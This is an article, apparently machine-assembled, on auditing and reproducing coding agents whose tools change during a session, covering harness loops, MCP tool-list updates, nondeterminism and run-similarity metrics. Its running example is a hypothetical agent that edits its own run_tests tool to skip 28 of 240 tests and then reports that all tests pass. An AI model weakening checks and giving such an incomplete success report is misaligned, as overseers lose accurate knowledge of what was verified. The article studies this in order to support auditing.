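# Reproducing and auditing coding agents whose tools can change while they run

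## What can change inside a coding agent while it works

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project through a surrounding program called the harness. The model itself only produces text. The harness assembles the context the model reads, offers it tools, executes its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka speculates that a leading open-weight model in a similar harness could perform on par with the proprietary models in these two. If he is even roughly right, changing the harness halfway through a session is close to changing the agent.

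Many harnesses change while the agent is working. A user connects a new source of tools, an extension alters the prompt, or the agent rewrites one of its own tools and carries on. A runtime mutation is a change during a session to what the harness offers the model or to what the model's calls do. The final patch and closing message can look the same whether or not a mutation took place, so reviewers can't rely on them to detect one.

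### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describe nearly the same cycle for their two products.

1. The harness builds a request. In Codex this has three main parts: instructions, a list of tool definitions, and the input. The input opens with a message about the sandbox (which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask the user), goes on to project instructions and the working directory, and ends with the user's message.
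2. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, for instance a shell command to run.
3. The harness checks the call. Typical checks, in Raschka's account, are whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file path lies inside the workspace. If the call passes, the harness executes it. If a rule forbids it, Claude Code returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result.
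4. The harness appends the output to the history and sends everything again.

The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a "turn", while Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn the model runs the test command and gets back three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. Its only evidence that they pass is the text the test command returned.

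The model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains, so Claude Code re-sends the system prompt, the project context and the earlier conversation every time. If the harness sends a different tool description in the next request, the model has no copy of its own to compare it with. The request includes each tool's name, description and argument schema, but the code that runs when the model calls the tool stays with the harness. The tool surface is the set of tools the model can call at a given moment, including their names, descriptions, schemas and code.

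### Which parts can change, and what the model sees of it

Harness makers document mid-session changes mostly because of cost. Model providers reuse computation for a request up to the point where it first differs from the previous one, so a change near the top forces them to reprocess everything after it. Bolin and Anthropic therefore both list the changes that cause this reprocessing. Their lists are a fair guide to what reaches the model, but they leave a large gap because a change can alter what a tool does without altering the request.

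The table draws on those lists, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and the release notes of Pi, a small open harness built to extend itself. In the table, a "server" is a program that supplies tools from outside the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so.

| Part | Who can change it | Does the model see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The user, by connecting a server or plugin; the server's operator; an extension; the agent, where it can write to the tool files | Usually, from the next request. Claude Code by default keeps the first list and lets the model load later tools on demand |
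| Tool description or argument schema | The tool's author, the server's operator, an extension, an agent that can edit the tool | It sees the new text once the harness sends it, with no sign that the text is new |
| Tool code | Anyone who can write to the file, including the agent; for a remote tool, its operator | No, unless the agent made the edit itself or the output gives it away |
| System prompt and instruction files | The harness's maker, through an upgrade; the user; an agent with write access to the files | Often late. Claude Code reads the main instruction file at the start and holds it in memory |
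| Permission settings | The user or the organisation | In Codex, a new message describes a changed sandbox or approval mode. In Claude Code, a rule against particular commands shows only when the harness refuses a call |
| Model | The user; a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that names another model; the harness itself | The new model receives the old conversation. Codex also swaps in instructions specific to that model |
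| Installed packages | The user, or the agent through the shell | As output, if the agent ran the installation; otherwise only when something behaves differently |
| Repository | The user, the agent, any other process with access | Claude Code adds a note when a file the model has read changes on disk. The old copy stays in the history |

Some of these changes happen without a person triggering them at the time. A server can announce a new tool list mid-conversation. In Claude Code, when a safety classifier flags certain requests, the harness re-runs the request on a fallback model and continues the session on that model. A reviewer of the trajectory, the time-ordered record of the agent's actions and the outputs it received, would then be wrong to assume that one model produced all the actions.

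An edit can also take effect long after it is made. If a user changes Claude Code's main instruction file an hour into a session, the new instructions don't take effect until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a summary (compaction), reloading the file from disk in the process. Similarly, if the user denies an entire tool, Claude Code by default leaves the tool's definition in the request, so the model still receives the definition of a tool it can no longer use.

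Entries like these go out of date quickly. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a mid-session change of output style took effect only after the user cleared the conversation or started a new one. Since that version, it has taken effect from the next message. Any record of a session should therefore include the harness version along with the other parts in the table. A runtime manifest lists all of these parts as they were at one moment.

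### Why people want live reload

Live reload means loading changed tool or extension code into a running session without restarting it. hugobowne's *Building Agents That Build Themselves* describes a simple version. Python normally loads a module once, so a tool written during a session would be unavailable until a restart. The workshop agent keeps its tools in a single file, and whenever the harness fetches the tool list or executes a tool, it checks the file's modification time and reloads the module if that time has changed. The model can read the file, append a new tool that follows the existing pattern, and call it in the next step. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a file-creation tool and used it at once. It also deleted its own shell tool from the file, which removed the tool from the registry.

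Ronacher (2026) explains that Pi's users are meant to ask the agent to write any ability it lacks, and that live reload lets the agent write, reload and test an extension in a loop until it works. Tools that an extension registers after startup become available to the model without a reload command. An extension can also trigger a full reload. Because a reload replaces the extension runtime, Pi's documentation warns that code running afterward must not reuse state from the old runtime. A reload can therefore change the state an extension held in memory as well as its code.

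In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against writing all the tools beforehand, because nobody knows which tools a problem needs until work on it has begun. Their agent starts with only a shell. After each step, a short message prompts it to reflect on its progress and consider whether a tool would help. For one library-catalogue project, it wrote a script to print files in MARC, a bibliographic format that ordinary shell commands handle badly. A standard toolbox would probably not have included such a script. Xia, Wang and colleagues add that too many tools can mislead a model, and that agents often revise a tool after first using it.

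Xia and colleagues' measurements support the case for tool creation, though less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems from real repositories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool creation and 76% with it, a difference of seven problems. On all 500 problems, it rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark flawed ("SWE-bench Verified", September 2026), so the absolute scores deserve little weight. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 problems because it failed to understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. For strong models, though, the gain is cheap. Xia and colleagues estimate that a single run of one rival method, which improves the agent on a benchmark before deployment, costs about $22,000.

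In this design, the tools are scripts that the agent runs through the shell. The list of tool definitions in the request therefore never changes, even as the set of scripts the agent works with keeps growing. A reviewer with only a log of tool definitions would see one shell tool from beginning to end.

Tools can also persist after a session ends. Health Samurai's *Coding Agent* sketches an agent that writes a script for release notes and, the third time, saves it as a procedure in the project, loads it into the live runtime and calls it on the next turn. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reserves the term self-evolution for changes that alter how the agent solves later tasks, beyond improving the current solution. Under that definition, an edited test tool counts if it stays in the project and affects later tasks, but not if it disappears when the session ends.

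Ronacher, who supports live reload, concedes that when tools are loaded into the model's context, a reload can confuse the model about why earlier calls behaved differently. The system in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) generates a missing function, tests it in a separate process, and loads it only after the tests succeed. Even with this check, a tool can pass its own tests and still do less than its name implies. In *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, Garralda-Barrio (2026) wants every change to a harness to be observable, versioned, validated and reversible, with a stated purpose and rollback conditions, but the paper is conceptual and tests none of this.

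### The edited test tool

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a failing date-parsing test in a repository with 240 tests. One of its tools, `run_tests`, runs the suite and returns the result. At step 12 the agent edits the code of `run_tests` to skip 28 slow tests, and the harness reloads the tool. At step 19 the agent reports that all tests pass.

After the edit at step 12, "tests pass" refers to 212 tests instead of 240, although the tool has the same name and quite possibly the same description. The edit need not be an attempt to deceive. Repeatedly prompting the agent to consider whether a better tool would speed up its work encourages this kind of edit, and developers also skip slow tests while they work on something else.

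The report at step 19 doesn't show whether the 28 skipped tests would pass. They may all be fine, or the date fix may have broken one of them. The date-parsing test may also be among the slow tests that were skipped, in which case nothing has checked the fix. The closing message is consistent with all of these, so the reviewer has to ask what "tests pass" meant when the agent wrote it, and whether someone who was not watching the run can find out.

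### Re-run, replay and audit

People often call all of this reproducibility, and the word covers three different aims.

A re-run does the task again with live model calls, aiming for the same behaviour. This is the hardest aim to achieve because the harness samples each response from the model, and a different response at step 3 can lead to different tools by step 12. Each re-run is therefore a new sample of behaviour. If ten re-runs of the date-parsing task never touch `run_tests`, they help estimate how common the edit is, but they don't show whether it happened in the original run.

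Replay steps through a recorded run using the recorded model and tool responses. It doesn't call a model, so sampling can't affect the result, but it can only show what was recorded. If the recording includes the text that `run_tests` returned but not the tool's code, replay will reproduce the passing result without revealing the 28 missing tests.

Auditing instead aims to let a reviewer establish what happened. In the example, the reviewer needs the code of `run_tests` before and after step 12, the time of the reload, and the output behind the claim at step 19. Claude Code already records some of this routinely. It writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine and takes a snapshot of files before it edits them. With such a record, the reviewer can read the edit, count the tests that remained, and conclude that the report covered 212 of 240 tests, even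 if no later run takes the same path.

Identical re-runs would not show whether the agent's final statement is accurate, either. If an agent made the same edit to `run_tests` every time, in a harness that never records tool code, each run would end in the same misleading sentence. A reviewer with a record of the tool code can see the edit. They can also restore the original `run_tests` and, without the agent, run the 28 skipped tests against the final state of the repository to see whether they pass.

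## How a change of tools during a session makes two runs diverge

Suppose an agent does the date-parsing task twice, editing `run_tests` at step 12 in one run and leaving the tool alone in the other. The trajectories will almost certainly differ, but the edit may not be the reason, because two runs usually diverge even when the tools don't change. To work out what the edit contributed, a reviewer has to know where a tool change affects a run and how much the runs would have varied without it.

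### A run as a chain of choices

At each step the model chooses an action and an output comes back. The probability of a particular run is the product of these choices and outputs over all its steps:

P(run) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ, Sₜ) × q(oₜ | aₜ, Sₜ, Eₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is the history (everything in the request except the tool definitions). Sₜ is the tool surface, oₜ is the output, and Eₜ is the state of everything else the tools can read or change, such as the repository, the clock and remote services. The p term describes the model's choice, and the q term describes the tool's response.

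The formula adapts one from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary. The tutorial defines an agent's state as its goal, conversation, memory, currently available tools and environment, and it counts how a tool works as part of the environment. Separating the tool's workings from the environment helps here because an agent that edits its own tools changes how they work during the run.

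A new tool description or argument schema changes p, since the model reads it. New code behind an unchanged definition changes q but not p at that step. A changed system prompt affects the run through hₜ. In each case, once an action or output differs, the difference becomes part of the history and affects every later choice.

The tool surface S is the same at every step if the tools are fixed, but if the agent can edit them, Sₜ₊₁ depends on aₜ and therefore partly on chance. A slightly different sentence at step 3 might lead one run to have an edited `run_tests` at step 13 when the other doesn't. The tool change would then be a result of the earlier divergence as well as a cause of further divergence.

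### What varies when nobody touches the tools

A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws the next one at random, favouring high scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, so fixing the generator's state, the model, the context and the numerical environment makes it repeatable. Users of a hosted model rarely control all of these.

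Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For one agent, the median was token 5. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always takes the top-scoring one. When they set the temperature to zero, the median moved to token 56, which is still very early in a coding session.

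One of their pairs shows how a small difference between runs can change the result. A model at temperature zero had to make a class in the web framework Django iterable. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one planned to search for the class and the other planned to check the source code. In the next tool call, one run searched a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file produced a patch that put the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax, while the other produced a correct fix.

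Runs can differ at temperature zero because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference like this can change which one ranks first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested greedy decoding (always taking the top token) under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that it did not guarantee the same output. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

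Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes from minute to minute. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the underlying library can split up its sums differently depending on the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab that gives varying load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason hosted models are inconsistent. The post rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. If the post is right, an agent's next action can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

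Whoever runs the server can fix much of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom GPU routines that give bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs with changing batches. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with less overhead that narrows the gap between outputs at different numerical precisions. It adds under 4% to latency for small batches on one type of GPU, but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Customers who only send requests to someone else's server can't use either method.

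Faults in model serving add to the variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A team that changed its agent's tools during those weeks could easily have blamed that change for the worse responses.

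### New wording, new order

The best evidence that tool definitions affect a model's choice comes from experiments with duplicate tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that needed one tool and offered two functionally identical copies of it. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first-listed copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The researchers then added a sentence to one copy's description, claiming that it was the most effective tool for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. With the order of the copies balanced, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

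Some of the effective edits don't describe what the tool does. When an edit added that a function "is maintained", GPT-4.1 used it nearly five times as often as an otherwise identical function, but the edit made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Changing the model halfway through a session could therefore change which tools the agent picks from the same list.

Tool order also affects models newer than GPT-4.1. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that order mattered in every model it tested, most of all when the descriptions gave the agent no basis for choosing. Two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical tools 72 percentage points more often than the second. But when one description praised a tool whose stated limit was too small for the request, the smaller of those models strongly favoured whichever tool was listed second. In a five-tool list, GPT-5.4-mini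 and two other models chose the tool with the most promotional description in every trial, regardless of its position. Claude chose it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The tools in these experiments competed with each other, but `run_tests` may have no competitor. If the agent rewrites the description of `run_tests`, the experiments suggest at most that it may call the tool more or less often, or use the shell instead. They apply more directly if the agent leaves `run_tests` unchanged and adds `run_tests_fast` alongside it, because the model then has two tools that both seem able to do the job. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) studies this situation, in which no candidate is wrong and any shift in selection reflects a preference. A reviewer might then find that whether the agent ran 240 tests or 212 depended on which tool was higher on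 the list.

The order can also change without anyone editing a tool. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a server return its tools in the same order each time, but doesn't require it. A harness connected to several servers has to merge their lists. If it adds each list as it arrives, a slow network connection can reorder the tools.

### Updates to the harness

Harness makers sometimes change the surrounding text themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes the company made to its products, none of them to the model.

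One change added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic later removed lines one at a time under a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. Another change lowered the default reasoning effort, which Anthropic reversed after about a month because users found the agent less intelligent.

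The remaining change is the closest to a runtime mutation. To save money, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. In the formula, the tool surface stayed the same while hₜ kept losing material.

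Two people could run the same version of Claude Code on the same task, and only the one who took a long break during the session would trigger the bug. Anthropic's reviewers and automated tests missed it, and the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, their combined effect looked like a general decline. A version number would have narrowed the search, but for this bug a reviewer would also have needed the time of each request and the history the harness sent with it.

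### The same call to different code

If both runs of the date-parsing task call `run_tests` with no arguments at step 13, their actions are identical, but the tool's original code runs 240 tests in one and its edited code runs 212 in the other. If a slow test fails under the original code, that agent will probably investigate it, while the other sees only passes and moves on. Their later choices differ because their histories contain different test results.

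If the tool prints the number of tests, comparing the two trajectories shows the difference at step 13. If it prints only "all tests passed", it could return the same text in both runs. Both agents might then make the same choices up to step 19 and send the same final message. So matching trajectories don't show that the tools did the same work.

In this example the edit appears in the agent's own history, but an edit by the operator of a remote tool would not. Hydari and Iqbal's remedy for this kind of variation is to work from snapshots or recorded tool outputs. A random seed can't help because it doesn't control anything outside the model.

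### A reload that lands one step later

Two runs that make the same edit to a tool can still diverge if the harness loads the edit at different times. Suppose the agent saves a new version of `run_tests` at step 12 and calls the tool at step 13. If the harness reloads the tool before the call, the new version runs 212 tests. If it reloads just after, the old version runs all 240, and the 28 extra tests might show the agent that its date fix broke something. From step 14 on, both runs have the same tools, but their histories differ.

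The agent in hugobowne's workshop narrows this gap by checking the tool file each time it executes a tool. A harness that waits for a reload command, or reloads between turns, leaves a wider gap. Pan's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* describes a further complication with remote servers. The server announces a change while the model is generating its response, but the harness waits until the turn is over to fetch the new list. The model then ends its turn by calling a tool it chose from the old list, and the server resolves the call against the new one. Pan gives no measurements of how often this happens, but the sequence is plausible.

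### A change that survives the session

A tool saved to disk becomes part of the next session's starting point. If someone runs the date-parsing task ten times on one machine and the third run leaves its edited `run_tests` in place, runs four to ten begin with the 212-test version. They are no longer independent samples of the same agent. They might look more consistent than the first three, because none of them needs to make the edit again.

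Resetting the repository between runs can leave behind tools that the agent added. In a session published on Traces, a user asks an agent for a small calculator tool, and the agent saves it under `~/.pi/extensions/`, in the user's home directory. Starting again from a fresh copy of the project would leave that file in place. A colleague who cloned the repository to reproduce the work, however, wouldn't get the tool.

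### When the model's list of tools is out of date

The user in that session then asked the agent which tools it had. It named several, including ones for reading, editing and writing files, but not `calculate`, which it had just written. When the user asked about `calculate`, the agent replied that the tool belonged to the Pi runtime and wasn't available in its environment. The user told it to try anyway, then said they had reloaded the extension. The agent still refused, saying the tool would appear in its tool list if it were available.

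The reload may have failed to put `calculate` into the request, in which case the agent was right. Or the definition may have been there, and the model relied on its own earlier denials, which were still in the history. We can't tell from the published trace which happened, because it doesn't include the tool list that the harness sent. The agent also never tried to call `calculate`, which would have produced a useful result or error message.

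When tools come from a server, the tool list passes through more steps before the model reads it. The current MCP specification, which Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July, describes how the client (the part of the harness that communicates with the server) learns about changes. Together, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Subscriptions* (2026) describe a procedure with four steps.

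1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool, along with a figure called `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh.
2. If the client wants to hear about changes, it opens a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for tool-list changes specifically. The server must not send kinds of notification that the client hasn't asked for.
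3. When the list changes, a server that has declared the `listChanged` capability should send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message on that stream. The message doesn't contain the new list or any description of the change.
4. The client drops its copy and sends `tools/list` again.

A client can miss a change of tools in several ways. It gets no notification if it never subscribes. A client connected to a local server over standard input and output has to subscribe again if the connection drops, because the server doesn't keep the earlier subscription. Under the specification, servers "should" send the notification, but they aren't required to.

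Some servers change their tool list without sending a notification. *Agent Behavior for Tool Resynchronization*, written by the online-shop platform BigCommerce shortly before the July release, warns that the company's tool list can change mid-session when a user's role changes, or when the company alters a feature flag or a server setting. The server sends no notification for the last two kinds of change. The company suggests fetching the list again every 60 seconds or at the start of each turn. A thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, reports that Cursor ignores the notification, so a user who logs in through one tool has to restart the session to get the other tools.

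The new specification rules out one source of divergence: with a compliant server, the agent's own calls on a connection shouldn't determine which tools it sees there. A server's tool list may change over time and may depend on the user's credentials, but it must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A server that reveals more tools once the agent has called a "discovery" tool, a pattern the Cursor thread describes, appears to break this rule. No similar rule covers an agent that edits local tool files.

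### What a cached list does to a run

Clients keep a copy of the tool list to avoid requesting it at every step. In the official Python library for MCP, the client caches the list by default and reuses the stored copy for identical requests within the `ttlMs` period. A change notification removes the stored list even if that period hasn't ended. A client that isn't subscribed to these notifications, though, may keep using the old list until the period ends. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) states that `ttlMs` is a hint and that the server may change its tools sooner.

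The specification's example sets an expiry time of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, during which a coding agent can take many steps. Because expiry depends on clock time, a slower model response can make the refresh happen at step 12 instead of step 13 in an otherwise identical run. A server can also send a long tool list in pages, each with its own expiry time, and the specification doesn't guarantee that the pages agree. The client can then end up with a list that contains duplicates or gaps and that the server never offered as a whole.

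The effect of an outdated copy on the run depends on what has changed.

| Change on the server | What the model reads from the old list | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Nothing about it | The agent does the job another way, or guesses the name |
| Tool removed | The old definition | The server returns an error |
| Description reworded | The old wording | The call works, but the model chose it on outdated grounds |
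| New required argument | The old schema | The server rejects the call |
| New code, same definition | A definition that is still current | The call works and the output may differ |

Of these changes, only removing a tool or adding a required argument reliably produces an error, and harnesses may handle that error differently. The specification's example of an unknown tool uses error code -32602, while BigCommerce returns -32601. A harness that refreshes its tool list on only one of these codes would recover with one server and keep failing with the other.

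The worst case for a reviewer is a change to a tool's code that leaves its definition the same. The list of tools hasn't changed, so the notification doesn't apply, and fetching the list again returns what the client already had. A harness could follow the specification and still miss an edit like the one to `run_tests`. Fingerprints of tool definitions, which a later section covers, also fail to detect such an edit unless they include the code.

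Pan argues that models can guess tool names because the names are predictable. A model that has encountered many project trackers may try `create_issue` without having read that such a tool exists. If the server added the tool a few seconds earlier, the call succeeds, because the request contains only the tool's name and doesn't identify the list the model took it from. If another run of the same task made the same guess a few seconds sooner, before the server added the tool, the call would produce an error. Pan suggests that harnesses refuse any tool name missing from their own list, which would make both runs fail in the same way but would also block some useful calls.

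### Thirty steps

These effects add up over a run. Suppose two runs that have agreed so far have a 0.97 probability of agreeing at the next step. The chance that they agree through all 30 steps is then 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. "Agree" has to mean something like making the same tool call and getting an equivalent output, because Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that word-for-word agreement rarely lasts even one step.

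If a tool changes in one run after step 15, the chance that the two runs agree at each step might fall from 0.97 to 0.90 for the remaining 15 steps. The chance of a full match would then be 0.97¹⁵ × 0.90¹⁵ ≈ 0.63 × 0.21, or about 13%. Both per-step figures are invented for illustration.

In 100 such pairs of runs, about 37 have already diverged by step 15, before the tool changes, and another 50 diverge in the 15 steps after. Without the change, about 23 pairs would still have diverged in those last 15 steps, so the change is responsible for only a little over half of the later divergences. A reviewer with a single pair of runs can't tell from the timing alone whether the tool change caused them to diverge.

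The calculation assumes that agreement at each step is independent of the others, and that its probability is the same for every task and at every step within each half of the run. Real runs don't meet these assumptions. Two runs will almost certainly both read the file named in the request, but they may agree only about half the time when choosing between two plausible fixes. Agreement also varies between tasks. If half the tasks have a per-step agreement of 0.99 and the other half 0.95, the average is still 0.97, but the share of pairs that match throughout rises from 40% to 48% because runs on the easier tasks match so often. A tool change can also reduce agreement at just one step. If agreement drops to 0.50 for the first call to the edited tool and then returns to 0.97, 21% of pairs match throughout.

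The product also ignores everything after the first difference between two runs. Two runs that read the same two files in opposite order fail to match, even if they go on to write the same patch.

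## Measuring how far runs diverge

The per-step agreement figures in the thirty-step calculation were invented. To get real ones, a team has to run the agent many times, score how similar the runs are, and compare runs where the tools could change with runs where they were fixed.

### Scoring how alike runs are

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines one measure for the order in which an agent calls its tools and another for the arguments it passes.

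Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from repeated runs of one task. For each pair of runs, it takes the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The score is an average over all pairs:

similarity = mean over pairs of (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer run)

In the date-parsing task, two runs might call read, edit, test, while a third calls read, test, edit, test. The two identical runs score 1 as a pair. Each of the other two pairs differs by one insertion, and the longer run has four calls, so each pair scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The mean over the three pairs is 0.83.

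Argument consistency compares the arguments that two runs pass in their tool calls at each step. The score for a step is the number of name-and-value pairs the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. These scores are then averaged across steps. If one run calls a test tool with `path=tests/` and `verbose=true`, and the other uses the same path with `verbose=false`, the calls share one of three distinct pairs, so the step scores 0.33.

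Matching calls by step number causes problems in longer runs. The extra test in the third run above moves its edit from step 2 to step 3, so the measure never compares that edit with the same edit in the other runs. Yagubyan lists this as a limitation. For coding agents, it would be better to match calls by edit distance first and then compare the arguments of matched calls.

Both measures ignore the code behind a tool. Two runs that read, edit and then test have a similarity of 1 even if one ran 240 tests and the other 212. Adding a content hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of each tool's code to its name before comparing fixes this. The original and edited `run_tests` then count as different tools, and the pair scores 0.67. Computing the score with and without the hash is useful, because a high score by name and a low one by hash means the runs followed the same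 path with different versions of the tools. Conversely, if one run creates `run_tests_fast`, its similarity to the others falls even if the new tool does almost the same job as `run_tests`.

### How consistent agents are with fixed tools

Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each model ten times on each task, for 1,140 recorded runs. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (mean tool sequence similarity was 0.87) but varied more in the arguments they passed (mean argument consistency was 0.69). Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

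Deliberately vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", made the agents less consistent. Argument consistency was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the rest. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

Higher similarity was also associated with correctness. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task at a similarity of 0.90. Those at or above 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those below. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness, probably because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

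These figures may overstate the link between similarity and success. Easy tasks tend to produce runs that are both similar and correct, so part of the gap could come from differences in task difficulty. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because a run counted as wrong if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool also lowers a run's similarity to the others.

The study is a poor guide to coding agents in other ways too. Its newest models are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input. None of the tasks involved coding, and no tool changed during a run. Yagubyan tested only one temperature, 1.0. So 0.87 is best read as an example of what the measure produces when the tools don't change, and a team needs its own baseline.

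### Early differences and late drift

Yagubyan concludes that a monitor could catch most divergence by checking only the first two tool calls against a reference run. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that failing runs drift away from successful ones late and gradually.

Lee analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For each task, he collected the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs and called this set the canonical path, although it ignores order. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined. He scored each model against a set built from other model families' runs, so that its own usual tool choices would not inflate its score.

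He then looked at the 22.5% of model-and-task combinations in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Unlike Yagubyan's comparison, this holds the model and the task constant. Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. In a separate analysis by stage, the gap was indistinguishable from zero at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through a run, barely significant at 75%, and clear only at the end. One call outside the canonical set raised the chance that the next would be too by 22.7 percentage points.

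The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Yagubyan records when two runs first differ, whether or not the difference matters, while Lee records when successful runs begin to look different from failed ones. Two runs can open with different tools and both succeed, as many do in Lee's data. Among runs that began with the less common first tool for their model and task, 51.3% succeeded, which is no better or worse than chance.

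Run length explains much of the rest. Yagubyan's easy tasks averaged 1.9 tool calls and his hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps are most of the run. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns, so two steps are only the first tenth. Coding sessions are usually closer in length to Toolathlon tasks, so a monitor that stopped after two calls would probably miss the drift associated with failure. It would also stop ten steps before the edit to `run_tests`.

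Lee's finding about timing deserves some caution because a run can have used at most two tools after two calls, which leaves little room for a gap in adherence to appear. He also concedes that something else about a run could cause both the drift and the failure. For example, an agent that has misread the task may start trying unusual tools because it is already stuck. He estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this estimate comes from a statistical model, and he did not restart any runs to check it.

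Adherence is also flawed for agents that write their own tools. A tool that exists in only one run can't belong to the canonical set, so every useful new tool counts as a deviation.

### Studies in which the tools change

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a mid-session tool change on a coding agent's run, whether the change comes from the agent's own edit or from a live reload. Xia and colleagues compared success with and without tool creation but didn't measure how runs diverged after a particular change.

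The closest experiment is in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026). An agent handles scheduling requests for 90 turns, with access to three groups of simulated tools that do the same work. Only one group is reliable at a time. The reliable group changes without warning while the tools' names, descriptions and schemas stay the same, so the agent finds out only when calls fail.

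To separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation, Ye splits each run at turn 40 into three continuations with the same history. The reliable group stays the same in the first, switches back to the group that worked at the start in the second, and switches to a group that has never worked in the third. The table gives the share of turns after the split in which the agent completed the task, with 16 runs per model.

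| Model | No change | Return to the original group | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Changing tools without changing their definitions can therefore do a lot of damage, and how much depends on the model. GPT-5.5 held up mainly because it kept calling several groups at once, which is wasteful but usually includes one that works. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to stick with a single group.

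These figures don't apply directly to the edited test tool. Ye's tools return a failure message when they stop working, which gives the agent a reason to try something else, but `run_tests` keeps reporting success after the edit at step 12.

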